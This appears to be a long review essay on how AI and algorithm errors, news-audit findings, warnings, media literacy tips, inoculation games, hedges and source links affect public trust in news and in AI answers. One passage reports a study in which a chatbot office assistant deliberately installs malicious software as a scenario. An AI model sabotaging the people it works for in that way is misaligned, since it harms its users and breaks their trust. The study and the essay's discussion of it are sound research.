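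Every group that rated an algorithm in these experiments had first read about a failure, so some of the gap may have existed beforehand, if people already expected algorithms to make more mistakes than officials. But a general dislike of algorithms would not obviously disappear when people learn that algorithms differ from one another, so the result with the note suggests that at least some of the gap comes from people generalising from one algorithm's failure to other algorithms.

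The failures also seemed to affect trust in public bodies. After reading about a failed police algorithm for preventing child abuse, people rated their trust in a different police department that used an algorithm at 2.52 out of 7, compared with 4.02 when both stories were about a person. By the paper's estimate, transference accounted for only 0.36 points of that 1.5-point gap. Much of the rest may be dislike of the police using algorithms for such work, which people could have felt without hearing of any failure.

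### Tests with chatbots

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) included the comparison that Longoni's experiments lacked. About 720 Americans read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human, who either deliberately installed malicious software or installed ordinary software for work. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely such assistants in general were to act immorally. A second experiment with 684 people gave the assistant a name and asked about all AIs and all humans.

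| Group that people rated | After normal behaviour | After one member's sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 |
| Human assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 |
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 (not significant) |

People thought worse of AIs in general after one AI committed sabotage, but sabotage by one human did not have the same effect on their view of humans. They still rated AIs as less likely than humans to act immorally. The experiments concerned deliberate harm, and distrust may spread differently after an unintentional error, such as a wrong date.

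*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports a newer experiment in which 240 people used one simulated AI to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images. The researchers scripted its answers so that its accuracy differed between tasks. People whose estimate of its accuracy was 10 points lower at the end of one task tended to start the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points lower. Part of this link may exist because some people trust AI more than others do at every task.

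People also revised their estimates only about half as much as Bayes' rule prescribes, so unjustified doubt could fade slowly. It could also affect whether people accept the AI's answers, since that depended mainly on how accurate they thought the AI was.

That experiment involved a single system. Biswas and colleagues also describe *One Bad Apple* (Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, 2024), which found that poor performance by one algorithm made people less willing to use unrelated ones. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether a factual mistake by one company's chatbot makes people reject correct answers from another's.

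The kind of mistake an AI makes probably affects how much trust it loses. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) quotes a study that found people infer too much from AI failures on tasks that humans find easy. A chatbot that gets a well-known date wrong might lose more trust than one that gets a difficult legal question wrong, even if the date error is a poor guide to the accuracy of its other answers.

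### How often AI assistants misreport the news

AI assistants that answer questions about the news can damage trust in both themselves and news outlets, because their answers often name the outlets they draw on. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran one of the largest tests of these answers with the BBC. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages.

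The broadcasters collected about 3,000 answers to common questions such as "Can Trump run for a third term?" The German broadcaster DW reports that journalists then judged the answers against their own expertise and professional sources, without knowing which assistant had written them. They used the criteria from an earlier BBC study. According to Digital Content Next's *AI assistants error prone when it comes to news* (2025), there were seven criteria, including accuracy, attribution and impartiality, and reviewers rated each answer as having significant, minor or no issues.

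The EBU and BBC found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers. Sourcing was the most common, with significant problems in 31% of answers, while 20% had significant problems with accuracy. A correct answer could still count toward the 45% if its link led to an article that didn't support it.

Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, far more than the other assistants, according to the EBU findings in beSpacific's *Largest Study of Its Kind Shows AI Assistants Misrepresent News Content*. If each assistant gave the same number of answers, the other three averaged about 35%. Gemini had significant sourcing issues in 72% of its answers, while the others were all below 25%. Someone who assumed the other assistants' sourcing was as bad as Gemini's would have judged them much too harshly.

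The assistants seemed to be improving. According to ASIS International, an association for security professionals, 51% of answers had significant issues in the BBC's February 2025 study, compared with 37% in the later one, apparently on similar questions. The EBU called its study the second round and wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no third round appears to be out yet.

*AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (July 2026) is a larger audit that used a different method. It covers 41,331 summaries of 13,777 news articles by Chrome, Edge and Perplexity's browser, Comet. An AI model split each summary into sentences and compared them with the original article. On average, the article fully supported 82.8% of the sentences. Another 14.7% contained something the article could not confirm, which leaves about 2.5% that contradicted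 it.

This looks far better than the EBU's figures, but the two studies count different things. If 2.5% of sentences are wrong and the mistakes are spread at random, about 18% of eight-sentence summaries will contain at least one, which is close to the EBU's 20% for accuracy. The browsers' task was also easier, since they only had to summarise an article they already had.

Other recent tests suggest that chatbots' weaknesses depend on the question. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, reports that six chatbots challenged false claims more often than four search engines did on 30 questions based on propaganda. But Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, describes chatbots that got facts right but handled context poorly, in ways that could support conspiracy theories.

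### Who gets the blame

In May 2025, the research company Ipsos surveyed 2,000 British adults for the BBC about mistakes in AI news summaries. *Audience Use and Perceptions of AI Assistants for News* (BBC and Ipsos, 2025) reports that just over a third of them, and half of those under 35, trusted AI to summarise information accurately.

When asked who was at fault for a mistake, 20% of respondents blamed the AI technology, 18% the company providing it and 13% the news providers. In the same report, 35% instinctively agreed that the news source should be held responsible. People often agree with a statement they would not have picked from a list, so the 13% is probably the better guide to how many people mainly blame news providers.

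Some participants in the survey's focus groups did doubt the outlet. One woman who saw the BBC named beside a faulty summary said it almost made her not want to believe the sources listed. But the survey's published figures cover responsibility, not how much a mistake lowered trust in the BBC or any other outlet. The BBC also has an interest in the question, since AI companies summarise its journalism.

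Trust can also spread from news outlets to AI systems. Reeves (2026), in *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands*, reports a survey suggesting that people trust AI answers only as much as the outlets those answers cite. If so, people could believe a claim because an assistant attributes it to an outlet they trust, even if the outlet never made it.

### Separating the error from the warning

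When someone loses trust after an AI mistake, the cause could be the mistake itself or being told about it. The experiments differ in which of these they can detect.

| Study | What differed between groups | What the comparison can show |
|---|---|---|
| Longoni and colleagues | Whether an algorithm or a person had failed | Whether doubt about algorithms spreads further |
| Manoli and colleagues | Whether the assistant had behaved badly | The effect of the bad behaviour |
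| BBC and Ipsos | Whether a notice pointed out the error in a summary | The effect of the warning |

In the Ipsos survey, everyone saw a summary that contained a real error, and half also saw a notice such as "Journalists have checked this response and found it contains factual errors". According to the report, the share of people whose instinct was to reject a statement of trust in AI news summaries rose by 11 percentage points once they knew about the errors. The report is unclear on whether this compares the two halves of the sample. If it does, the rise is well beyond chance, and the notice caused it, since both halves saw the same errors.

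Without a notice, many people may miss the error. Only 38% instinctively said they would question an AI-written summary, although 64% agreed it was important to watch for errors. An unnoticed error doesn't reduce trust in the assistant, but it leaves the reader with a false belief. A loss of trust after a correct notice may therefore be an improvement, as long as it doesn't spread to more reliable assistants or to the outlet whose reporting the assistant got wrong.

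Williams-Ceci's experiments with search results came closest to separating the effect of a warning from the effect of an error. A warning banner lowered trust in accurate results, but nearby false results did not measurably do so. A similar test for AI assistants would show four groups either an accurate or a faulty summary, with or without a warning, and then ask everyone to rate their trust in a second assistant and in the outlet the summary cited. The group that saw an accurate summary without a warning would be the baseline. Lower trust among people who saw only the error would be due to the error, and lower trust among those who saw only the warning would be due to the warning.

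### Trust in news and in AI

The EBU's media director, Jean Philip De Tender, has made a much broader claim. The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds* quotes him as saying that when people don't know what to trust, "they end up trusting nothing at all". The EBU study can't support this, because it scored AI assistants' answers and did not measure trust.

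Surveys show trust in news falling. The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) covers 97,520 people in 48 countries and territories. On average, 37% said they trusted most news most of the time, down from 40% in each of the previous three years and the lowest figure since the survey first asked in 2015. Only 20% trusted answers from AI chatbots, and 62% were concerned about fake news online, up four points in a year.

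These levels depend heavily on the question. In Britain, 6% trusted chatbot answers in the Reuters survey, whereas just over a third told Ipsos that they trusted AI to summarise information accurately. Trust is also higher among active users, at 44% according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*, though this may be because people who trust chatbots are more likely to use them.

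People don't seem to have stopped trusting everything. In the five countries where trust in news overall fell most, it fell much further than trust in any individual outlet. This fits the German experiment, in which readers visited a trusted newspaper more after a quiz on AI fakes. It also fits the finding that institutional trust didn't change in most of Hoes's comparisons.

Trust in news overall can fall even if nobody changes their mind about any outlet. The Reuters Institute points out that people are getting more of their news from social media, which they trust less. Suppose people trust 45% of the news they get from traditional outlets and 22% of what they see on social media. If a tenth of their news moved from the first to the second, their average trust would drop by 2.3 points. The share of people using social media and video networks for news rose by only three points in a year,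 so the actual shift is probably smaller and unlikely to explain the whole fall. The institute also mentions political instability and politicians' attacks on journalists.

### Why a trend can't show what labels did

Labels and warnings have become more common while trust has fallen, but so have many other things that could lower trust. The EU's labelling rules cannot explain the fall, because the Reuters survey took place in January and February, months before the rules began to apply in August (Tobitt, 2026).

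Trust in news in the United States fell by five points, to 25%, between the 2025 and 2026 surveys, while Meta was replacing its fact-checkers' labels with Community Notes. This trend supports neither the claim that warnings destroy trust nor the claim that removing them does.

A staggered rollout, in which labels reach some places earlier than others, would give better evidence. Researchers could compare the change in trust where labels had arrived with the change over the same period where people were still waiting for them:

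effect of labels = (change with labels) − (change without labels)

Suppose trust falls from 40% to 35% in places with labels and from 42% to 38% in places without them. Four points of the five-point drop in the labeled places would probably have happened anyway, so the labels would account for one point. If places got labels on different dates and trust dipped after each date, a single election or scandal would be an unlikely explanation. Results from the places that got labels first would also show whether the loss lasted, and only a lasting loss would count as blanket distrust.

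The method assumes that trust would have changed by the same amount in both sets of places without the labels. This assumption is doubtful if a company introduces labels first where it expects trouble, such as in countries about to hold elections. The method also needs a lot of data. With one country in each set and 2,000 people per survey, the margin of error on the estimate would be about four points either way, too wide to detect a one-point effect.

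The EU's rules offer little opportunity for such a study because they began to apply in every member state on the same day. Meta has a better opportunity in Latin America, where it is testing Community Notes that the public can't yet see. It could show the notes to randomly chosen groups of users in turn, and survey all the groups about particular true and false stories and their trust in news outlets.

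## Lowering belief in false news without lowering belief in true news

General warnings tend to lower belief in both true and false news. To do better, a message has to help people tell the two apart or raise their belief in true news directly. How much either approach can help depends on how people judge news without a warning.

### How people judge news without a warning

In *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, Pfänder and Altay (2025) pooled accuracy ratings from people who had received no warning or training. On a scale from 0 to 1, true stories averaged 0.60 and false ones 0.36, before adjusting for study size. After that adjustment, true stories were rated 1.12 standard deviations higher than false ones, a large gap. Among the 42,074 people for whom the researchers had individual answers, about 80% rated true news higher than false news.

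A perfect judge would rate every true story 1 and every false story 0. People on average rated true stories 0.40 too low and false stories 0.36 too high, so they erred slightly more by doubting true news than by believing false news. Across all the studies, this lean towards scepticism was small, at 0.32 standard deviations. About 59% of individuals leaned that way, and 35% towards believing too much.

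The lean is small, but most stories on a real news feed are true, so doubt about true stories would account for most of the error. If 5% of stories are false, the average errors above imply that about 95% of the total error comes from true stories. This overstates the problem somewhat, since 0.60 may be a sensible rating for a true headline that someone has never seen before.

People leaned clearly towards disbelief when a story went against their politics, but not when it suited them. They could tell true from false about equally well in both cases. They were also more sceptical in studies that showed headlines with a picture and a summary, as on social media, than in studies that showed headlines alone. If the format itself causes this, people may already be a little wary of anything that looks like a Facebook post.

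The main reason for caution is how researchers choose false stories. Most take them from fact-checking websites, which probably pick claims that already look suspicious. Three of the papers instead used software to collect headlines from news outlets soon after publication. The 10,170 Americans in those studies were worse at telling true from false, and they erred towards believing false stories. The usual finding that people are too sceptical may therefore hold only for fairly obvious falsehoods. With more ordinary ones, an intervention may have more false belief to remove, but people may also find them harder to recognise.

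### Why small gains in belief in true news count for so much

In the simulation in *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?*, raising belief in reliable news by a point or two did as much good as eliminating belief in misinformation. Writing the score as a formula shows when this holds. Let p be the share of news that is misinformation, R the share of reliable news that people accept, and M the share of misinformation that they accept:

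score = (1 − p) × R − p × M

Eliminating belief in misinformation raises the score by p × M. Raising belief in reliable news by an amount g raises it by (1 − p) × g. The two are equal when

g = p × M / (1 − p)

With the paper's starting values (p = 5% and M = 30%), g is 1.6 percentage points, as before. If misinformation were twice as common, g would be 3.3 points. If p stayed at 5% but people accepted 90% of misinformation, g would be 4.7 points. The conclusion therefore doesn't depend on the exact figures, as long as misinformation is rare.

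This result depends on misinformation being rare for everyone. The 1,000 simulated people see very different amounts of news, but misinformation makes up the same expected share of each person's news. For someone who gets half of their news from unreliable sources, g would be 30 points, and reducing belief in falsehoods would be well worth the effort. Acerbi and colleagues cite a study in which labels rating the reliability of news sources improved the news diets of the 10% of people whose diets were worst. In other studies, such labels have had inconsistent effects and often none.

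The score also rewards credulity. The average person in the simulation scores 55.5 out of a possible 95, while someone who believed everything would score 90. In reality, people would have more reason to lie if everyone believed everything, and misinformation would probably become more common. The paper tests a version in which accepting misinformation makes it spread. Misinformation became common only when this effect was about 100 times stronger than the same effect for reliable news. The paper recommends only small increases in trust, and this result suggests that they wouldn't make misinformation common.

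Finally, the simulation compares the benefits of two hypothetical changes without asking which would be easier to achieve. Even a one-point gain in belief in reliable news would require an intervention that can produce it. Marking some true stories as verified can make people less willing to share true stories that aren't marked. Acerbi and colleagues mention more promising results, including an experiment in which tips on checking information made people more likely to accept scientific information from reliable sources they didn't know. But in another experiment, digital literacy training increased belief in news from prominent mainstream outlets and reduced it for less prominent ones, so similar training could hurt small local newspapers while helping national ones.

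### Tips for recognising reliable news

Most media literacy tips teach people what to distrust. In 2024, Sacha Altay, Andrea De Angelis and Emma Hoes tested the opposite approach in *Media literacy tips promoting reliable news improve discernment and enhance trust in traditional media*. Their 3,919 American participants read tips for spotting false news, tips for recognising reliable news, a mixture of the two, or no tips.

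All three sets of tips improved discernment in both accuracy ratings and what people said they would share. The tips on false news reduced belief in false headlines, the tips on reliable news increased belief in true ones, and the mixture did both, but the differences between the sets were small. The tips on reliable news also increased trust in traditional media.

The researchers also varied the share of true headlines. The mixture worked best when 75% of the headlines were true, while the other two sets worked best when half were true. This favours the mixture for everyday use, although even 75% is well below the estimated 95% on ordinary news feeds.

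The tips did better with true news than the general warnings tested by Clayton et al. and Williams-Ceci et al. But participants saw the tips and the headlines together, in a survey. People who see the same tips at the top of a feed may scroll past them, or forget them before the next doubtful story appears.

The tips for spotting bias in the experiment by Hoes and colleagues were meant to protect belief in accurate news, but they lowered it in both the United States and Poland. The effect of tips may also depend on the subject of the news. According to *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism*, earlier studies found that short tips like Facebook's improved people's judgement of political news in several countries, with gains that lasted for weeks. Yet the paper's own intervention made American adults more sceptical of both accurate and inaccurate news about cancer. Perhaps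 readers who know little about cancer research can follow the advice to be careful but can't tell which stories to doubt.

### Warnings that put the threat in proportion

Warnings about misinformation can also tell people how rare it is. *Striking the balance between fake and real*, by Hameleers and van der Meer, tested this on 1,105 Americans. One message, headed "How to spot fake news and misleading information", gave conventional advice, such as to be sceptical of headlines. The other, headed "How to recognize trustworthy and accurate information", gave similar advice but added that very little information is fake and that most regular news can be trusted. Each message had a general version and a version about the war in Ukraine. A control group read about repairs to a Rembrandt painting.

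Participants then judged eight true and eight false statements, half of them about the war. They could answer "true", "false" or "unsure", which counted as 1, −1 and 0, so total belief in each set of eight could range from −8 to 8. The table shows the change in that total compared with the control group.

| Message | Belief in false statements | Belief in true statements |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake news, general | −0.13 | −0.08 |
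| Spotting fake news, about Ukraine | −0.24 | −0.19 |
| Recognising reliable news, general | −0.36 | +0.07 |
| Recognising reliable news, about Ukraine | +0.04 | −0.03 |

None of these changes was statistically significant, and none of the messages measurably improved discernment. The general message about reliable news had the most encouraging results, but they could easily be due to chance.

A drop in belief in true statements as large as the one Clayton found would probably have shown up, though. The margin of error for true statements was about half a point either way, or 3% of the scale, and Clayton's drop was 4% of a different scale. Even the conventional message, which closely followed the tips platforms use, caused no such drop.

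The statements may have been too hard for any short message to help. Depending on the statement, between 21% and 54% of participants were unsure about it, and 60% rejected the true statement that crime in the United States had fallen to its lowest level in 27 years. Advice to read carefully does little to help people judge a statistic like that, which they would need to look up.

After finding no overall effects, Hameleers and van der Meer ran an unplanned analysis comparing people who trusted the media with people who didn't. For a person with average media trust, a score of 3.62, the general warning lowered belief in true statements by an estimated 0.17 points or so. The paper's larger figure, a drop of 1.26 points, applies to someone whose media trust is zero. The estimated drop shrinks by 0.30 points with each point of trust.

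If the pattern is real, general warnings reduce belief in true news most among people who already distrust the media. Hameleers and van der Meer recommend tailoring warnings to particular issues and to the audience's level of trust. That advice needs to be tested in a new experiment, because an unplanned search through several messages and outcomes can easily turn up a pattern by chance.

Van der Meer's earlier experiment, which used only true headlines, also found no measurable harm from a message that put the threat in proportion. Such messages therefore seem fairly safe for true news, but there is little evidence that they protect people from false news.

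### Do training games teach people to judge news or to doubt it?

Games take longer than tips and require more effort. In *Bad News*, which takes about 15 minutes, players act as producers of fake news and try to attract followers without losing credibility. They learn six techniques, including impersonating people, exploiting emotions and spreading conspiracy theories. *Go Viral!* takes about five minutes and covers three techniques used in misinformation about COVID-19. Both games are based on "inoculation" theory, the idea that a weak dose of manipulation prepares people to resist stronger ones, as a vaccine prepares the immune system.

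Early studies reported that players rated fake news as less reliable after a game. In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed data from five papers to see whether players had become better at telling true news from fake or just more suspicious. They measured discernment with the area under the curve, the method Higham recommends, and measured response bias separately. The table shows the average changes from before the game to after it, in standard deviations.

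| Measure | Played a game | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to tell true from fake | +0.17 | +0.09 | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Tendency to disbelieve all items | +0.57 | +0.16 | 0.41 (significant) |

The control groups, which played *Tetris* or no game, were needed because people can change their ratings simply by taking a test twice. Once the researchers accounted for this, the games had no clear effect on discernment but made people more sceptical in general.

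The largest study seemed to be an exception. Discernment among its 13,564 players rose slightly after they played *Bad News*, from 0.88 to 0.91 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But they judged only three fake items and two true ones, and the true ones were obviously reliable. If nobody doubts the true items, a general rise in suspicion will mainly lower belief in the fake ones and look like better judgement. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham think this explains the gain. Their explanation is plausible, but they arrived at it after seeing the result, and the study had no control group.

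Their wider conclusion about discernment is also less certain than their paper's title suggests. The reported statistics suggest that the true difference in discernment between players and control groups could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations. An improvement of 0.4 would be worthwhile, so the reanalysis doesn't settle whether the games work. The evidence that players become more sceptical is stronger, with a range of about 0.1 to 0.7.

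The scepticism can last, although the evidence comes from small experiments. In one with 118 people, who were tested repeatedly, players of *Bad News* were still more sceptical 13 weeks after the game than before it. In another with 110 people and a single follow-up, the effect had disappeared after nine weeks. The repeated tests may have reminded players of the game. Both experiments used 18 fake headlines and only three true ones, too few to measure doubt about true news well.

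In one of the original studies of *Go Viral!*, players rated true posts as more manipulative straight after the game, but not a week later. The study also tested simple infographics, which made people more suspicious of fake posts without having the same effect on true ones, but this benefit was gone within a week. These ratings are an imperfect measure of belief, because a true post can be written manipulatively.

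### The replies to the reanalysis

The later and much larger *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* found that inoculation improved discernment without making people generally sceptical. Stafford describes it as a direct rebuttal of the first reanalysis.

The two analyses mainly conflict over scepticism, which the first found and the second did not. They disagree less about discernment than it may seem, because the range in the first leaves room for a moderate improvement. The second covers more studies, which is a good reason to give it more weight, but an average over many games and videos doesn't guarantee that each one leaves belief in true news intact. *Inoculation Theory As A Design Approach To Game-Based Misinformation Interventions*, a review that cites the second analysis, still describes researchers as disagreeing about whether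 the games improve discernment or risk making people more sceptical of all news.

Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024) accepted that the games might cause undue scepticism. In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, they tried to fix this by adding a short exercise at the end of the games. In their first experiment, players rated the reliability of headlines and said which manipulation technique, if any, each one used. They then learned whether they had been right.

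A player who spends 15 minutes producing fake news in one of the games sees many examples of manipulation but gets little practice in recognising honest reporting. The exercise adds that practice, and its feedback on real headlines shows players when they have been too suspicious, which a warning can't do.

In two experiments with 191 and 321 people, players who received feedback were better after a week at identifying both misinformation and real news than players who received none. Leder and colleagues also added exercises to the online versions of *Bad News* and a similar game, *Harmony Square*, and surveyed about 4,400 players. Players who received feedback were again better at telling misinformation from real news, mainly because they judged real news more accurately.

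The online results are weaker evidence because the researchers could not assign players at random. They compared people who played at different times, with and without the exercise, and those people may have differed in other ways. The two smaller experiments are more convincing, but they also compared one version of the game with another. They show that adding feedback improves the game, but not whether the game works better than feedback alone. Researchers could test this by giving a third group the practice and feedback without the game.

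Researchers on both sides have a stake in the outcome. Sander van der Linden, who co-wrote the first large study of *Bad News*, also co-wrote the larger meta-analysis and the feedback paper. Higham has long argued for the statistical methods used in the reanalysis. Neither fact makes the results wrong, but a large test by researchers with no stake in the games would help settle the question.

Even a game that works has limited reach. People have played *Bad News* more than a million times, which is a lot for a research project but very little compared with a social media platform's audience. The online surveys also covered only people who chose to play and agreed to answer questions, who may have been more interested in misinformation than most. A school could set aside 15 minutes for a game with feedback, but a platform has only a few seconds of a user's attention. A short mixture of tips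 on false and reliable news is more realistic for platforms, if it also helps people outside a survey.

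## Cues that separate right AI answers from wrong ones

People can use a cue to decide which AI answers to doubt only if it appears more often, or looks different, when the answer is wrong. ChatGPT always displays the same notice that it can make mistakes, whether its answer is right or wrong.

### An example with 100 answers

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, of which 95 are right. A user who can't tell the right answers from the wrong ones accepts 90% of each. A general warning lowers acceptance of every answer by 10 percentage points. The user now accepts 9.5 fewer right answers and only 0.5 fewer wrong ones.

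Now suppose instead that software flags 80% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones as doubtful, and the user accepts only 40% of the flagged answers. The user loses 2.4 right answers and avoids 2.0 wrong ones.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notice | 85.5 | 4.5 | 86.0 |
| General warning | 76.0 | 4.0 | 77.0 |
| Flags, user rejects more flagged answers | 83.1 | 2.5 | 85.6 |
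| Flags, user checks every flagged answer | 86.0 | 0.9 | 90.1 |

The flags do far better than the general warning, but slightly worse than no notice if accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one count as equally bad. More than half of the flags mark right answers, just as more than half of the platform labels mark the wrong items when fakes are rare. The flags are worth having if accepting a wrong answer does at least 1.2 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, compared with 19 times for the general warning.

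The last row assumes that the user looks up each flagged answer and always finds the truth. That takes about nine checks and catches four errors. Without the flags, the user would have to check all 100 answers to catch five.

One common measure of calibration, which Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, use, is the expected calibration error. It sorts answers into groups by how confident people are in them and compares that confidence with the share that are right:

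calibration error = sum over groups of (n / N) × |average confidence − share right|

A general warning could eliminate an overconfident user's calibration error by making them 95% confident in every answer from this chatbot. With the flags, a well-informed user would be about 54% confident in a flagged answer and 99% confident in each of the others.

### "I'm not sure, but..."

A chatbot can express doubt about a particular answer in words. Kim, Liao and colleagues tested this in *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024) with 404 Americans, who each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which got four right and four wrong.

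Two groups saw hedges on half of the answers, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems"). A third group saw the same answers without hedges, and a fourth had no AI. All four groups could search the web.

| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI when it was right | Gave the same answer as the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% |
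| AI with first-person hedges | 90.2% | 52.2% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 88.7% | 59.9% |
| No AI | 77.9% | 35.3% |

Across all eight questions, first-person hedges raised people's accuracy from 64% to 73%. The smaller gain from impersonal hedges was not statistically significant. The separate results for right and wrong AI answers come from an exploratory analysis, so they are less certain than the overall result.

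People accepted right answers less often when those answers were hedged. The overall figures hide this because they average over hedged and unhedged answers, so both kinds of hedge appear to reduce over-reliance without reducing acceptance of right answers. Within the first-person group, people accepted about 93% of right answers without a hedge and 89% of those with one, compared with 56% and 48% of wrong answers. The drops were larger with impersonal hedges, from 95% to 83% for right answers and from 67% to 52% for wrong ones.

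The researchers had placed the hedges at random, so the hedges didn't indicate whether an answer was right. People still became better at rejecting wrong answers, probably because they looked things up. In the first-person group, people reported using their own web search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of the others. A cue unrelated to correctness can therefore still help if it leads people to information that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

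Random hedges would be a poor idea for an accurate chatbot, though. By the break-even formula, the first-person hedges do more good than harm only if more than roughly 30% of answers are wrong, and the impersonal ones only if more than about 43% are. Hedges that appear mostly on wrong answers would do much better. If hedges replaced the flags in the example and changed acceptance as much as the first-person hedges did here, the user would lose about 0.2 right answers and avoid about 0.3 wrong ones. These effects are small, but the benefit outweighs the harm even when only 5% of answers are wrong.

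First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system. Those who saw them rated their willingness at 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for those who saw no hedges. A company might therefore prefer impersonal hedges, which did not measurably reduce willingness but were less effective.

### Sources help more than explanations with wrong answers

Chatbots usually explain their answers, and many now link to sources. Some of the same researchers compared the two in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025). They asked 308 Americans eight difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil. A fictional chatbot called Theta gave each person four right answers and four wrong ones. Each answer came alone, with an explanation, with three links, or with both.

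| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people accept more answers, whether right or wrong, while sources made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that sources make an answer easier to check, while an explanation may make it feel complete without helping people judge it.

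Sources alone protected people best from wrong answers, but people accepted more right answers when they had an explanation too. Judging by the table, sources alone would lead to more correct decisions than both together only if more than about 43% of answers were wrong, so giving both looks better for a mostly accurate chatbot.

These percentages depend on unusual questions. The researchers picked questions that most people in a pilot test got wrong, so the right answers often sounded less plausible than the wrong ones. That is why people accepted more wrong answers than right ones when they had no other information to judge by. With ordinary questions, the starting levels would be different, and the effects might be too.

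Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source link, and 45 opened at least one in all four tasks that offered them. When the chatbot was wrong, people who opened a source got the question right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open any. When the chatbot was right, the figures were 82% and 75%. People chose whether to click, so some of the difference may reflect who they were and which questions they found worth checking.

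Kim and colleagues used real, relevant and mostly accurate sources, which chatbots don't always provide, as the European broadcasters' test of news answers showed. A link's value as a cue depends on what the linked page contains. If right and wrong answers both come with links, users can't tell them apart by whether a link is present. Yet some participants wrote that sources made an answer seem more credible, so a user who doesn't click could trust a wrong answer more because of a citation that fails to support it. The experiment can't show how often that happens, because it included no bad sources.

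Contradictions appeared in three of the chatbot's 12 explanations for wrong answers and in none of its explanations for right ones, so they were a cue that an answer was wrong. For example, the chatbot answered "yes" to the question about Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones. But this evidence comes from three questions, which may have differed from the others in other ways. Software could highlight contradictions, as Kim and colleagues suggest, but that would not help people spot wrong answers with consistent explanations.

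### Telling people where a system fails

A developer who can't tell which individual answers are wrong may still know which kinds of question a system handles badly. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested whether telling people about these weak points helps. The 225 participants each did one task, either spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images or identifying birds. Some worked alone, some had help from an AI, and some had both the AI and descriptions of its weak points.

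The AI's outputs were scripted to be right on 95% of 20 ordinary items, but on only 40% of one set of five harder items and 20% of another. The researchers told participants that the AI was 90% accurate. When a harder item came up, people in the third group also saw how accurate the AI was on that kind of item, for instance that it usually confused two species of woodpecker.

People with the descriptions did better than people working alone on the reviews and the birds, but not on the satellite images, where people were already about 90% accurate without help. More importantly here, the paper reports no significant difference in overall accuracy on any of the tasks between people with the descriptions and people who had the AI but no descriptions.

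The experiment did not report acceptance of right and wrong outputs separately, but the harder items come close to showing it.

- On the woodpeckers, where the AI was wrong four times out of five, people with descriptions did significantly better than people with the AI alone. People working without AI did too, so the descriptions mainly prevented the AI from misleading people about something they could see for themselves.
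- On the harder reviews, the descriptions made no measurable difference. This is odd, because a review is either real or fake. Someone who knows that the AI is right only 20% of the time on a certain kind of review could do the opposite of what it recommends and be right 80% of the time.
- On the ordinary items, where the AI was nearly always right, there was no sign that the descriptions put people off good advice.

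Cabrera and colleagues suggest that the descriptions also made people rely more on the AI for ordinary items, because a missing description implied that the AI was working well. This would resemble the implied truth effect, except that the implication was true. The accuracy figures for the reviews somewhat support this suggestion, but the paper does not report a significant difference from the AI alone.

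In their review, Blanchard and colleagues say the descriptions improved appropriate reliance across all three tasks, which is more than these results support. But the experiment had about 25 people in each group, so it could easily have missed moderate benefits.

The descriptions did not change how much people said they trusted the AI. The longer chatbot warnings did the reverse, lowering trust but hardly changing the AI's influence.

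A similar notice for a chatbot might appear only on legal questions and warn that the chatbot often gets the details of court cases wrong. How well this would work is unknown. Blanchard and colleagues found no study that compared, in the same experiment, how closely people scrutinize answers on error-prone topics and on safer ones.

### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

Language models produce text by assigning probabilities to possible next words, so software can calculate the probability a model assigned to its own answer. If that probability predicts accuracy well, software could use it to decide when the chatbot hedges.

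Steyvers and colleagues showed 301 Americans answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, and asked them to estimate how likely each answer was to be right. Participants saw only the answer and its explanation, not the model's confidence. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers measured that confidence as the probability the model gave to its chosen option. For short trivia questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true".

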